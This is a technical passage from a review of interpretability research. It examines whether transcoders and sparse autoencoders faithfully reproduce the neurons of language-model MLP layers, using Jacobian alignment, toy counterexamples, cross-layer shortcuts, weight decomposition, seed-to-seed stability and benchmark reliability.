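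A neuron counts as represented if the student keeps at least 70% of the original separation. In the student with 2,560 neurons, about 9% of the original neurons had a copy under a looser threshold, and another 7% were represented without one. This student reconstructs around 85% of the variance or more, but represents only about a sixth of the neurons by this measure.

A second test gave weaker support for the distinction. Shabalin and Piotrowski predicted each original neuron's activation from the student's neurons. The median $R^2$, the share of variance predicted, was 0.86 for copied neurons and 0.62 for those represented without a copy. It was 0.53 for neurons that were neither copied nor represented but had similar average activations. The student's neurons therefore still predict a considerable share of the variance in many neurons that fail the separation test.

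Separation can also stay high when the student loses some of the tokens a neuron promotes. Halving the student's output along $w_i$ on every token would halve both the numerator and the denominator, so $D_i$ would stay the same. If a neuron's output vector is the sum of two orthogonal parts, one for riding and one for machinery, a student that reproduced only the riding part could therefore still get the full separation score. A high score shows only that the output moves in roughly the right direction at the right times.

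### The bracket neuron

For example, a student represents neuron 4300, the bracket neuron, without having a copy of it. The student's closest match has a similarity of only 0.256. The student's neuron for brackets before citations has activations that correlate with neuron 4300's at 0.39, but the two neurons' output vectors are almost unrelated.

The student's separation is the sum of its neurons' contributions. The citation neuron contributes −6.2 and the whole student's separation is +1.8, so the other neurons contribute 8.0 in total. The neuron for dashes contributes 3.1 of this. The neuron for digits and the neuron for commas and line breaks also contribute.

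On 87 of the 100 tokens where the dash neuron fires most strongly, neuron 4300 is among the 32 most active neurons in the original layer. The dash neuron also pushes the output along the output vectors of several other original neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that a student neuron can be weakly aligned with many original neurons and still help to approximate all of them, and that combinations of such neurons make the approximation more accurate.

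One student neuron now reproduces part of the output of several neurons, which is the opposite of splitting a neuron into simpler parts. We can't assume that transcoders do the same, because they have many more units than the layer has neurons, so it is less necessary for one unit to cover several neurons. But only a few dozen latents can be active at once, and when none of them is a copy of a given neuron, any part of that neuron's output that is reconstructed must come from latents that represent other things.

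Researchers could check this with existing transcoders by calculating a separate FVU for each neuron's output direction. With $\hat w_i$ as the neuron's output vector scaled to length one, this would be

$$\text{FVU}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w_i \cdot (y - \hat y))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(\hat w_i \cdot y)} .$$

Unlike separation, this measure would detect an output with the right timing but the wrong size, but it would still combine all of a neuron's tokens into one number. To find out whether a transcoder keeps the neuron's effect on "ride" but loses its effect on "mechanical", researchers would need to compare the logit changes from $y$ and $\hat y$ for each group of tokens, on text where the neuron is active.

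## Do the latents compute the output in the same way as the neurons?

A transcoder could reproduce everything a layer's neurons promote and still compute it differently. Olah (2025) discusses whether transcoders are mechanistically faithful, meaning that they compute the layer's output the same way the layer does. He compares the problem to sorting, where different algorithms return the same list. He describes the note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, as very preliminary.

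The problem is less serious for SAEs, because an SAE only describes a set of activations. A transcoder also implies how the layer computes its output from its input, and if that is wrong, the transcoder may fail on inputs unlike its training data. Each transcoder has to match the real output after a single nonlinear step, which limits how far its computation can diverge from the layer's but still allows it to differ.

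### An absolute-value network

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh sparsity penalty learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, using the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that fires on $p$ and outputs $p$:

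$$f = \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b), \qquad \text{contribution to the output} = f\,p .$$

The original layer doesn't treat $p$ differently from any other input, so this latent represents something that the layer doesn't do.

A simplified example, with invented weights and no negative coordinates, shows the latent's advantage and the error it can cause. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, its activation on $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, so one latent produces the whole output, where the faithful solution needs three. The ordinary latents for the first three coordinates must then be inactive on $p$, or the output would be too large. In Olah's transcoder, their encoder vectors had rotated to achieve this. Suppose the latent for the first coordinate becomes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, and the other two change in the same way. Because no coordinate is negative, these latents still work when only one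 of the three coordinates is nonzero. But on the input $(1, 1, 0)$ every latent is inactive, so the transcoder outputs zero instead of $(1, 1, 0)$. If such inputs are rare, this mistake hardly affects the training loss.

The false latent needs both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and Olah found that the product of the two determined whether it formed. Web text contains plenty of repeated passages, so the same thing could happen in a language model. (If the model has itself memorised the passage, a latent for it is correct.)

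In the constructed example with three neurons, the latent that promotes only token A has the activation $\text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 - 2)$, which has the same form as the false latent here. So when a transcoder splits multi-token neurons, we can't tell from a latent's form, or from how well it reconstructs the output, whether it represents a combination that the model uses or an input that the transcoder has memorised.

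### Comparing Jacobians

Olah's proposed test is to compare how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian contains this information, as the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. If the input changes by a small vector $\delta$, the activation of an active latent changes by $e_j \cdot \delta$, and the output changes by that amount times $d_j$. Each active latent therefore adds one matrix of rank one, built from a single output direction and a single input direction. Neurons do the same, with the gradient of the activation in place of the encoder vector:

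$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} d_j\, e_j^{\top}, \qquad J_{\text{MLP}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, (\nabla_x a_i)^{\top}.$$

The sums are a better basis for comparison than the raw weights because they don't depend on the order of the units, or on whether a unit has a long encoder and a short decoder or the reverse.

At the repeated point $p$, the Jacobians for the first three coordinates are

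$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{false latent}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer outputs $(1.1, 1, 1)$, while the false latent outputs $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1)$. Their outputs are equal at $p$ but can differ at inputs close to it.

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$, summed over all entries, to the training loss. The false latent above would incur a penalty of 6. For a layer of Gemma 3 4B, each matrix would have about 6.6 million entries per token, so calculating the penalty directly would be very expensive. Olah uses the fact that, for a random vector $v$ with independent entries of mean zero and variance one,

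$$\mathbb{E}_v \big\lVert (J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}})\, v \big\rVert^2 = \lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2 ,$$

and the left side can be estimated without computing either matrix in full. In the absolute-value model, this removed the false latent, although the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder can also keep its L1 penalty low with latents that have large weights and very negative biases. These latents are barely active, but they still change the Jacobian a lot. The tanh penalty reduces this problem because it is closer to a count of active latents.

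Olah doesn't think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition distorts it. Suppose one concept is active, spread over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts. He would expect the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the active concept and nine small ones for the neurons' other uses. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds along a set of perpendicular input directions.) A transcoder that reproduced the nine small values would be modelling a side effect of sharing neurons.

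### The measurement on Gemma 3 4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared real transcoders with their MLP layers using Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians with each treated as one long vector. For the small Gemma Scope transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3. Using only the neuron-aligned latents gave the same value, and using only the others gave about 0.05. (Their appendix gives about 0.1 for the others across layers, with higher values in the last few.)

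The alignment of 0.3 is less bad than it looks, because an alignment of 1 is practically out of reach. With around 47 active latents, the transcoder's Jacobian has a rank of at most about 47, while the layer's can have a rank of up to 2,560. However, in the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, keeping only as many top neurons as the transcoders had active latents gave scores 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders', and fairly close to the best possible for that rank.

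Squaring the alignment gives the share of the layer's squared Jacobian that a group of latents could account for after the best rescaling. This share is 9% for the neuron-aligned latents and 0.25% for the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the neuron-aligned latents provide nearly all of the transcoder's first-order faithfulness, and that the others don't help explain the model's local behaviour.

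One reason to be careful is that the definition of a neuron-aligned latent gives it a head start. For two rank-one matrices,

$$\cos\big(d\,e^{\top},\, w\,k^{\top}\big) = \cos(d, w)\,\cos(e, k),$$

so a latent that passes the 0.7 threshold for both vectors has an alignment of at least 0.49 with its neuron's term, provided the neuron's gradient points along its effective encoder. The layer's Jacobian is a sum of such terms. A latent that combines several neurons has no similar guarantee.

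It could even score badly while being correct. Suppose the three neurons in the constructed example respond to orthogonal input directions of equal length, and in practice they always fire together with equal strength. The layer's output is then always a multiple of $(4, 0, 0)$. A single latent whose activation is the average of the three neurons' activations reproduces this output exactly.

| Replacement | Squared error (% of output) | Jacobian alignment |
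|---|---|---|
| One latent that promotes only A | 0 | 0.47 |
| A copy of neuron 1 | 50 | 0.58 |
| Copies of all three neurons | 0 | 1.00 |

The copy of neuron 1 scores higher than the combined latent, even though it wrongly promotes B and misses half of the output. The Jacobian includes the layer's response to changes that affect only one neuron, which never happen in this example. Its largest singular value corresponds to a change that raises all three tokens by strengthening neurons 1 and 2 and weakening neuron 3. So Olah's picture, where the active concept has the largest singular value, doesn't hold when the neurons cancel each other's effects. But a latent needs this cancellation to separate the tokens of a multi-token neuron, so Jacobian alignment may be biased against the latents that succeed.

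If a latent combines $n$ neurons with orthogonal input and output directions, its alignment with their joint Jacobian is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a score as low as 0.05 would take 400 neurons. Fewer would be needed if these latents were responsible for only part of the layer's Jacobian, or if the neurons cancelled each other more. I therefore think the result is decent evidence that most of the other latents don't represent small groups of neurons, but weak evidence that they don't represent larger groups.

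The result also doesn't cover the transcoder that separated the meanings of "red". That one uses TopK, and Shabalin and Piotrowski measured Jacobian alignment only for JumpReLU transcoders.

Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that the measure is also limited because it is first-order. It describes the response to very small changes, not to larger ones such as replacing "bicycle" with "engine". A JumpReLU latent just below its threshold contributes nothing to the Jacobian, although a slightly different input would switch it on and make the output jump. The measure is also sensitive to a few unusual units. In many layers, fewer than ten neurons or latents dominated the similarity until Shabalin and Piotrowski undid part of Gemma's output normalisation.

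### When the correct neurons are known

In the sparse story model of Korznikov and colleagues, the true output vectors are known. The transcoder came closer to them than the SAE did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 compared with 0.465. The SAE's encoder vectors were less similar, at 0.410.

The transcoder could have had an unfair advantage because its architecture was nearly identical to the layer's. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with different numbers of active latents and different sparsity methods, including BatchTopK, which selects the largest activations across a batch instead of at each token.

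| Setting | Transcoder | SAE decoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active latents | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| TopK, 4 active latents | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| BatchTopK | 0.701 | 0.411 |

The transcoder performed best in every setting, so its advantage seems to come mainly from learning the layer's function rather than from sharing the layer's exact form.

Still, the transcoder recovered the output vectors only partly. Its squared error was only about 1% of the output's, but a decoder vector with the average similarity of 0.709 has only about half of its squared length along the true vector. The average counts every neuron equally, including the 3.5% that practically never fire, so the transcoder may have recovered the common neurons much better. Even so, a very low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a transcoder has found the right output vectors, even when it has exactly the right number of latents.

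These neurons also didn't need splitting. Korznikov and colleagues came closer to the problem of multi-token neurons in a second experiment, where they trained an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. The normalised squared error was 0.078. Each sparse neuron was associated mostly with about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron with about 150 sparse ones. Dense neuron 310, for example, combined four unrelated functions: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". The dense neurons' output vectors resembled weighted averages of the associated sparse neurons' output vectors, with a similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline.

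This gives us multi-token neurons whose original parts we know. We could test splitting much more directly by training a transcoder on the dense layer and comparing its latents with the 8,192 sparse neurons. If they didn't match, the result would be hard to interpret, because the dense layer may have learned a different way to compute the output.

### How cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders can differ more from the neurons' computation because one latent can write to several layers. Lange and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, using a small model that computes a Boolean function in a known way. The transcoder's output was right, but its circuit was wrong because it replaced a computation with several steps by a sum of one-step computations.

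The function was (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The model's first layer has four neurons that test the two XORs:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has one neuron, which adds these four activations, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It fires only if both XORs are true.

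A cross-layer transcoder can skip the second step. For example, a latent with the activation $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ fires only on the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. It can write the correct first-layer output with one decoder vector and the correct second-layer output with another. Four such latents cover all the inputs for which the function is true. The trained transcoder learned such a lookup table, with no active latents in the second layer and perfect reconstruction on all 16 inputs. A per-layer transcoder couldn't do this, and kept the second step.

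The two circuits imply different results for interventions. If we erased the first layer's output before it reached the second layer, the model's final neuron would stop firing, whereas the cross-layer circuit implies that nothing would change.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because, once a latent is active, writing to another layer adds almost nothing to the penalty. For a cross-layer latent, $\lVert d_j \rVert$ in the tanh penalty is the length of all its decoder vectors concatenated. If one latent makes two orthogonal writes of length one to different layers, then $\lVert d_j \rVert = \sqrt{2}$. With an activation of 1 and $c = 4$, its penalty is $\lambda \tanh(5.7) \approx \lambda$, while two separate latents would have a total penalty of about $2\lambda$.

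The evidence from real language models is weaker because nobody knows the true circuits. Lange and colleagues report that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give very different explanations of the same behaviour. For example, when Gemma 2 2B completes a memorised software licence with the word "sell", the per-layer circuit includes general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer circuit looks more like pure memorisation, and either explanation could be right.

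Latents that write mostly to later layers tend to have low neuron alignment (the correlation is between −0.59 and −0.93, depending on the layer and model). Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a latent that correctly combined neurons from different layers wouldn't closely resemble any one of them either.

When a neuron promotes several tokens, a cross-layer latent may promote only one of them without reflecting how the model produces that effect. In the earlier example of cancellation between layers 10 and 14, a single latent that promotes only A would describe the total effect correctly, but it would leave out the separate step in which the model corrects the first neuron's output.

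### Decomposing the weights instead

Another approach is to divide up the model's own weights, so that the replacement keeps the original architecture. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

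$$W \approx \sum_c o_c\, r_c^{\top},$$

where $r_c$ is the direction a subcomponent reads and $o_c$ the direction it writes. In an MLP layer's last matrix, column $i$ is the output vector of neuron $i$, so $w_i \approx \sum_c r_{ci}\, o_c$. VPD therefore splits output vectors into parts that several neurons share. A part's activation is $\sum_i r_{ci}\, a_i$, so one neuron can cancel a part that another activates.

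For each token, a trained function gives every subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and trains the decomposition so that the model's predictions barely change. It chooses the values of $m_c$ partly at random and partly by searching for the combination that changes the predictions most.

This is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents together. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one has an effect, so both count as important. The rule also penalises lookup tables, because a subcomponent made for one particular text would interfere with other texts as soon as it was partly switched on for them.

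Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers and measuring how much the loss increased. With the usual training objectives, VPD increased the loss less for the same number of active units, under all three ways of counting them. This was partly because VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to reconstruct each layer. When the transcoders were also trained on the final predictions, VPD no longer did consistently better.

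The more informative test changed the inputs. Each replacement layer receives either the original model's residual stream (the clean-input setting) or a stream that already contains the errors of earlier replacements (the error-propagating setting). A replacement that computes the same function as the original layer should do about equally well in both. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

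| Replacement | Clean inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

An increase of 3 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct next token falls to about 5% of its original value. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with earlier errors learn both to imitate the layer and to compensate for those errors. Such a transcoder can work well as part of a replacement model without faithfully copying any layer.

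However, these transcoders aren't typical. Most in this report were trained to reconstruct one layer from clean inputs, without reference to the final predictions. The closest equivalents in this test, which were trained on the final predictions with only one layer replaced at a time, were the most robust, with an increase of 0.13 to 0.19 for a single layer and 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were used together. VPD's stability is also less surprising because its training includes many partial removals, which resemble both settings.

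VPD seems less prone to feature splitting than transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased VPD's capacity eightfold, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. They also found that 57.0% of latents in a small per-layer transcoder had several matches in a large one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD. This second comparison is less convincing, because VPD's subcomponents generally had low similarity across runs, and a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit.

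VPD doesn't fully meet its own standard of faithfulness either. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 when the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps, 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents destroy the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but don't think it should be complete, since a strong enough search can add up small amounts of interference from parts that are otherwise inactive. Their reason is similar to Olah's for not matching the Jacobian exactly, and it isn't clear in either case how much of the mismatch is harmless.

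## Do the same latents appear when the dictionary is trained again?

Training a dictionary starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If we train a transcoder twice on the same text and change only the seed, any difference between the two dictionaries comes from the random start, not from the model. Suppose one run splits a neuron into a latent for riding words and a latent for parenting words, and a second run splits it differently. The first split may then be a product of that run rather than a fact about the layer.

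Recurrence across training runs is necessary but not sufficient to show that a latent is real. Olah's false latent came from an input repeated in the training data, so a second run on the same data would probably learn it too.

### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no fixed order, so they matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one with an algorithm that maximized the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this once for encoder vectors and once for decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

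Only 42% of the latents were shared between training runs. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell when the dictionary was wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but many unshared latents also had good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation had a detection score of 0.865, yet its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A clear meaning is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features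 the model uses.

### The two-seed test on transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using TopK transcoders with 64 active latents. A latent recurs if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a latent in the other run. The two middle columns of percentages below are calculated from their counts. With 32k latents, for example, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron-aligned latents recur, compared with 2,200 of the other 24,700.

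| Latents in dictionary | Recurring | Recurring and neuron-aligned | Neuron-aligned latents that recur (%) | Other latents that recur (%) | Activations from recurring latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 7,600 | 94 | 9 | 29.6 |
| 65k | 13,000 | 9,600 | 94 | 6 | 24.9 |
| 128k | 16,500 | 11,100 | 94 | 5 | 21.6 |
| 256k | 20,400 | 12,600 | 89 | 3 | 20.4 |
| 1M | 22,000 | 10,500 | 91 | 1 | 13.7 |

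The gap between copies and other latents is very large, and the definition of a copy doesn't guarantee it. Two latents that each had a similarity of 0.7 to the same neuron, but were otherwise unrelated, would have a similarity of only 0.49 to each other and fail the test. But part of the gap could come from firing rates. Neuron-aligned latents fire far more often than the rest, and Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently firing latents tended to recur in all their runs. Comparing latents with equal firing rates would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

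SAEs on the MLP output of the same layer gave a similar result. With 262,144 latents and the looser 0.5 threshold for alignment, 83.4% of the neuron-aligned latents recurred, compared with 1.2% of the others.

At a width of 1M, 11,500 of the 22,000 recurring latents (52%) are not neuron-aligned, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's summary that only neuron-aligned latents recur across seeds is too strong. It is closer to true if we weight latents by how often they fire, because neuron-aligned latents produce 77% of the recurring latents' activations at that width.

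The last column may matter more to someone using a transcoder. Between 70% and 86% of activations come from latents without a close match in the other run, so most of the latents active on a sentence would change if the transcoder were retrained.

### Recurring latents that don't copy a neuron

JumpReLU transcoders are a bigger exception. At a width of 262k, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 67,000 recurring latents but only 13,000 neuron-aligned ones, so at least 54,000 latents recur without being aligned to a neuron. They do not explain these latents.

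These latents seem like the best place to look for a real split of multi-token neurons, because they are neither copies of neurons nor accidents of one seed. But they could instead be features of the training text that any run would learn, like Olah's false latent. There is some reason for doubt, because in the Gemma Scope transcoder, which also uses JumpReLU, the latents that don't copy neurons contributed little to the match with the layer's Jacobian.

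Recurrence depends on how a transcoder is trained as well as on its activation function. A TopK transcoder of the same width, trained with the code used for JumpReLU, had 28,000 recurring latents, compared with about 20,000 for the main TopK transcoder. Yet only 83,000 of its latents ever fired in the test, while 259,000 did in the main one. The very low recurrence rates in the table therefore apply to only one way of training transcoders. The two "red" latents come from an older transcoder that wasn't part of this test, so it's unknown whether they would recur.

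### How far latents move from their random start

One reason for the low rates is that many latents in the main TopK transcoders hardly changed during training. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the starting weights of two such transcoders with 262k latents and compared them with the weights after 15,000 steps. For neuron-aligned latents, the median cosine similarity between the starting and final encoder vectors was close to zero. For the other latents, the median was 0.48, and the values were spread almost evenly over the whole range. Two unrelated vectors in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

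A latent can fail the two-seed test just because part of its random start is left over. Suppose two runs learn exactly the same direction for a latent, but each encoder vector keeps a similarity of $c$ to its own starting vector. If the two starting vectors are orthogonal to each other and to the learned direction, the final encoder vectors have a similarity of

$$1 - c^2 .$$

This is below 0.7 whenever $c$ is above about 0.55. If values of $c$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, nearly half of the non-aligned latents would fail for this reason alone. The same leftover also lowers a latent's similarity to its neuron, so it could hide some copies of neurons.

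More training might remove some of this, since the transcoders were trained on about 490 million tokens and Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion for Pythia. But the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. A JumpReLU transcoder was trained on even fewer tokens, about 400 million, and its encoder vectors started at the same length as in the TopK runs. Most of its live latents still moved far from their starting directions, including those that didn't copy a neuron. Only the dead latents were spread over the whole range.

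### Starting the encoders at neurons

If latents tend to stay where they start, a better starting point could help. In neuron initialisation, Shabalin and Piotrowski set each encoder vector to a randomly chosen neuron's effective encoder plus a little noise, and set the decoder vectors to zero. At a width of 256k, the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the share for decoders rose from 12% to 93%. Training also reached the same loss faster and left fewer dead latents.

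The encoder result is mostly what we would expect from latents that barely move. The decoder result is more informative, because the decoders started at zero and had to learn the neurons' output directions. But a threshold of 0.5 is loose. In a transcoder with 32 active latents, about 69% of latents did not have both similarities above 0.6, and for most of these the decoder similarity was too low. Many decoder vectors therefore seem to point partly along a neuron's output vector and partly elsewhere.

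Neuron initialisation also makes recurrence less useful as a test, because two runs that both start at the model's neurons will resemble each other even if training adds nothing. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with an earlier study that matched latents between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection. Every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, so some of the matches may have come from the shared initialisation.

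### Several samples from one structure

An unstable latent could still describe something real. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) considers concepts that form a continuous curve or surface instead of separate directions. An SAE can capture one with a small group of latents that together span it, or with latents that each cover one region, like tiles. Position in a line of text is a plausible example. One run might have latents for 20, 30 and 40 characters and another for 25, 35 and 45, and neither set would be wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that their unstable latents may be tiles of this kind, but didn't test this.

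Whether tiles fail the two-seed test depends on the shape of the structure. On a flat circle, a tile shifted by 30 degrees has a similarity of 0.87 to the original and passes easily. If neighbouring tiles are orthogonal, a tile halfway between them has a similarity of at most 0.71 to each, so even a slight bend away from their plane can make it fail.

The best evidence for shared structure comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how likely each latent's decoder vector was to have a match above 0.7 in another run. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. With longer training, up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at around 8%.

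They then tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own random directions, and twenty lay in a single plane. The eighty reappeared in nearly every run, but the twenty in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupied a similar region of the space in every run. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the region's effective dimension was about 60% of the full space's dimension. A random subspace of that size would also contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove every unstable latent arises in this way.

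Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Explanations of the unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. In an untrained GPT-2, hardly any latents were stable, but the latents in general could still score as highly interpretable on automated tests.

Continuous structure is a more plausible explanation for some multi-token neurons than for others. If a neuron promotes a range of neighbouring numbers, the boundaries between latents may well be arbitrary. But riding and parenting aren't obviously points on one continuum. If a dictionary separates them because the model does, we would expect another run to separate them similarly.

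### Making dictionaries repeatable

Even two identical dictionaries can give different explanations of the same activation. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. A simple case has three decoder vectors in a plane:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1).$$

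Two active latents can produce the vector $(2, 1)$ as either $2d_1 + d_2$ or $d_1 + \sqrt2\, d_3$. If the first coordinate promotes "ride" and the second promotes "mother", the first sum uses a separate latent for each word, while the second includes a latent that promotes both. Matching only the decoder vectors between runs would miss this difference, so it helps that Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared encoders.

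Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations, apart from the order and signs of the latents. Their main condition is that a set of activations $z$ and its reconstruction $Dz$ have similar lengths:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

The example violates this condition. The difference between its two sets of activations is $(1, 1, -\sqrt2)$, which has a squared length of 4 but produces zero output. Checking every combination of latents would take far too long, so they require the condition only for combinations that occur in the data. Under further assumptions, such as accurate reconstruction and enough variety in which latents occur together, this weaker condition makes the activations nearly unique. Two versions of their SAE were more stable than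 standard TopK SAEs and had lower reconstruction error.

Ordinary SAEs often learn pairs of latents with opposite decoder vectors, which makes a dictionary harder to identify. One of Nelson and colleagues' changes avoids this by letting latents have negative activations. This partly reverses the split by sign, so a reader has to treat each latent as two units, as with a gated neuron.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. This method requires training several SAEs first, and it favours latents that recur, whether or not the model uses them. Changing the sparsity method may improve stability with less compute. At an equal explained variance of 0.902, 3.8% of latents were unstable with JumpReLU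 and 11.8% with TopK.

### Noise in the benchmarks

Researchers choose between training methods partly by benchmark scores, which also vary from run to run. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six evaluations from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests. Scores on the automated interpretability test varied enough when it was repeated on the same SAE that a difference of less than about 0.016 between two single runs is unreliable. The gap between transcoders and SAEs that Ye and colleagues found with a similar test was half that size, although their setup may have been more or less noisy.

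Retraining an SAE with a different seed adds more noise to its evaluation scores. Chanin trained four variants of an SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

Targeted probe perturbation, the benchmark that comes closest to testing whether latents separate functions, was among the worst. It removes the latents most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether the other classes can still be recognised. With 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable. With 500 removed, scores fell as the SAEs were trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using this benchmark.

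The most reliable benchmark was the set of 113 classification tasks on which Shabalin and Piotrowski compared single neurons with single latents. In Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron had an average AUC of 0.877 and the best latent 0.849. On one unchanged SAE, Chanin found that a difference of 0.004 in accuracy was enough to be reliable. AUC and accuracy are different measures, but noise in the evaluation probably doesn't explain the neurons' lead. A transcoder trained with another seed could still score differently.
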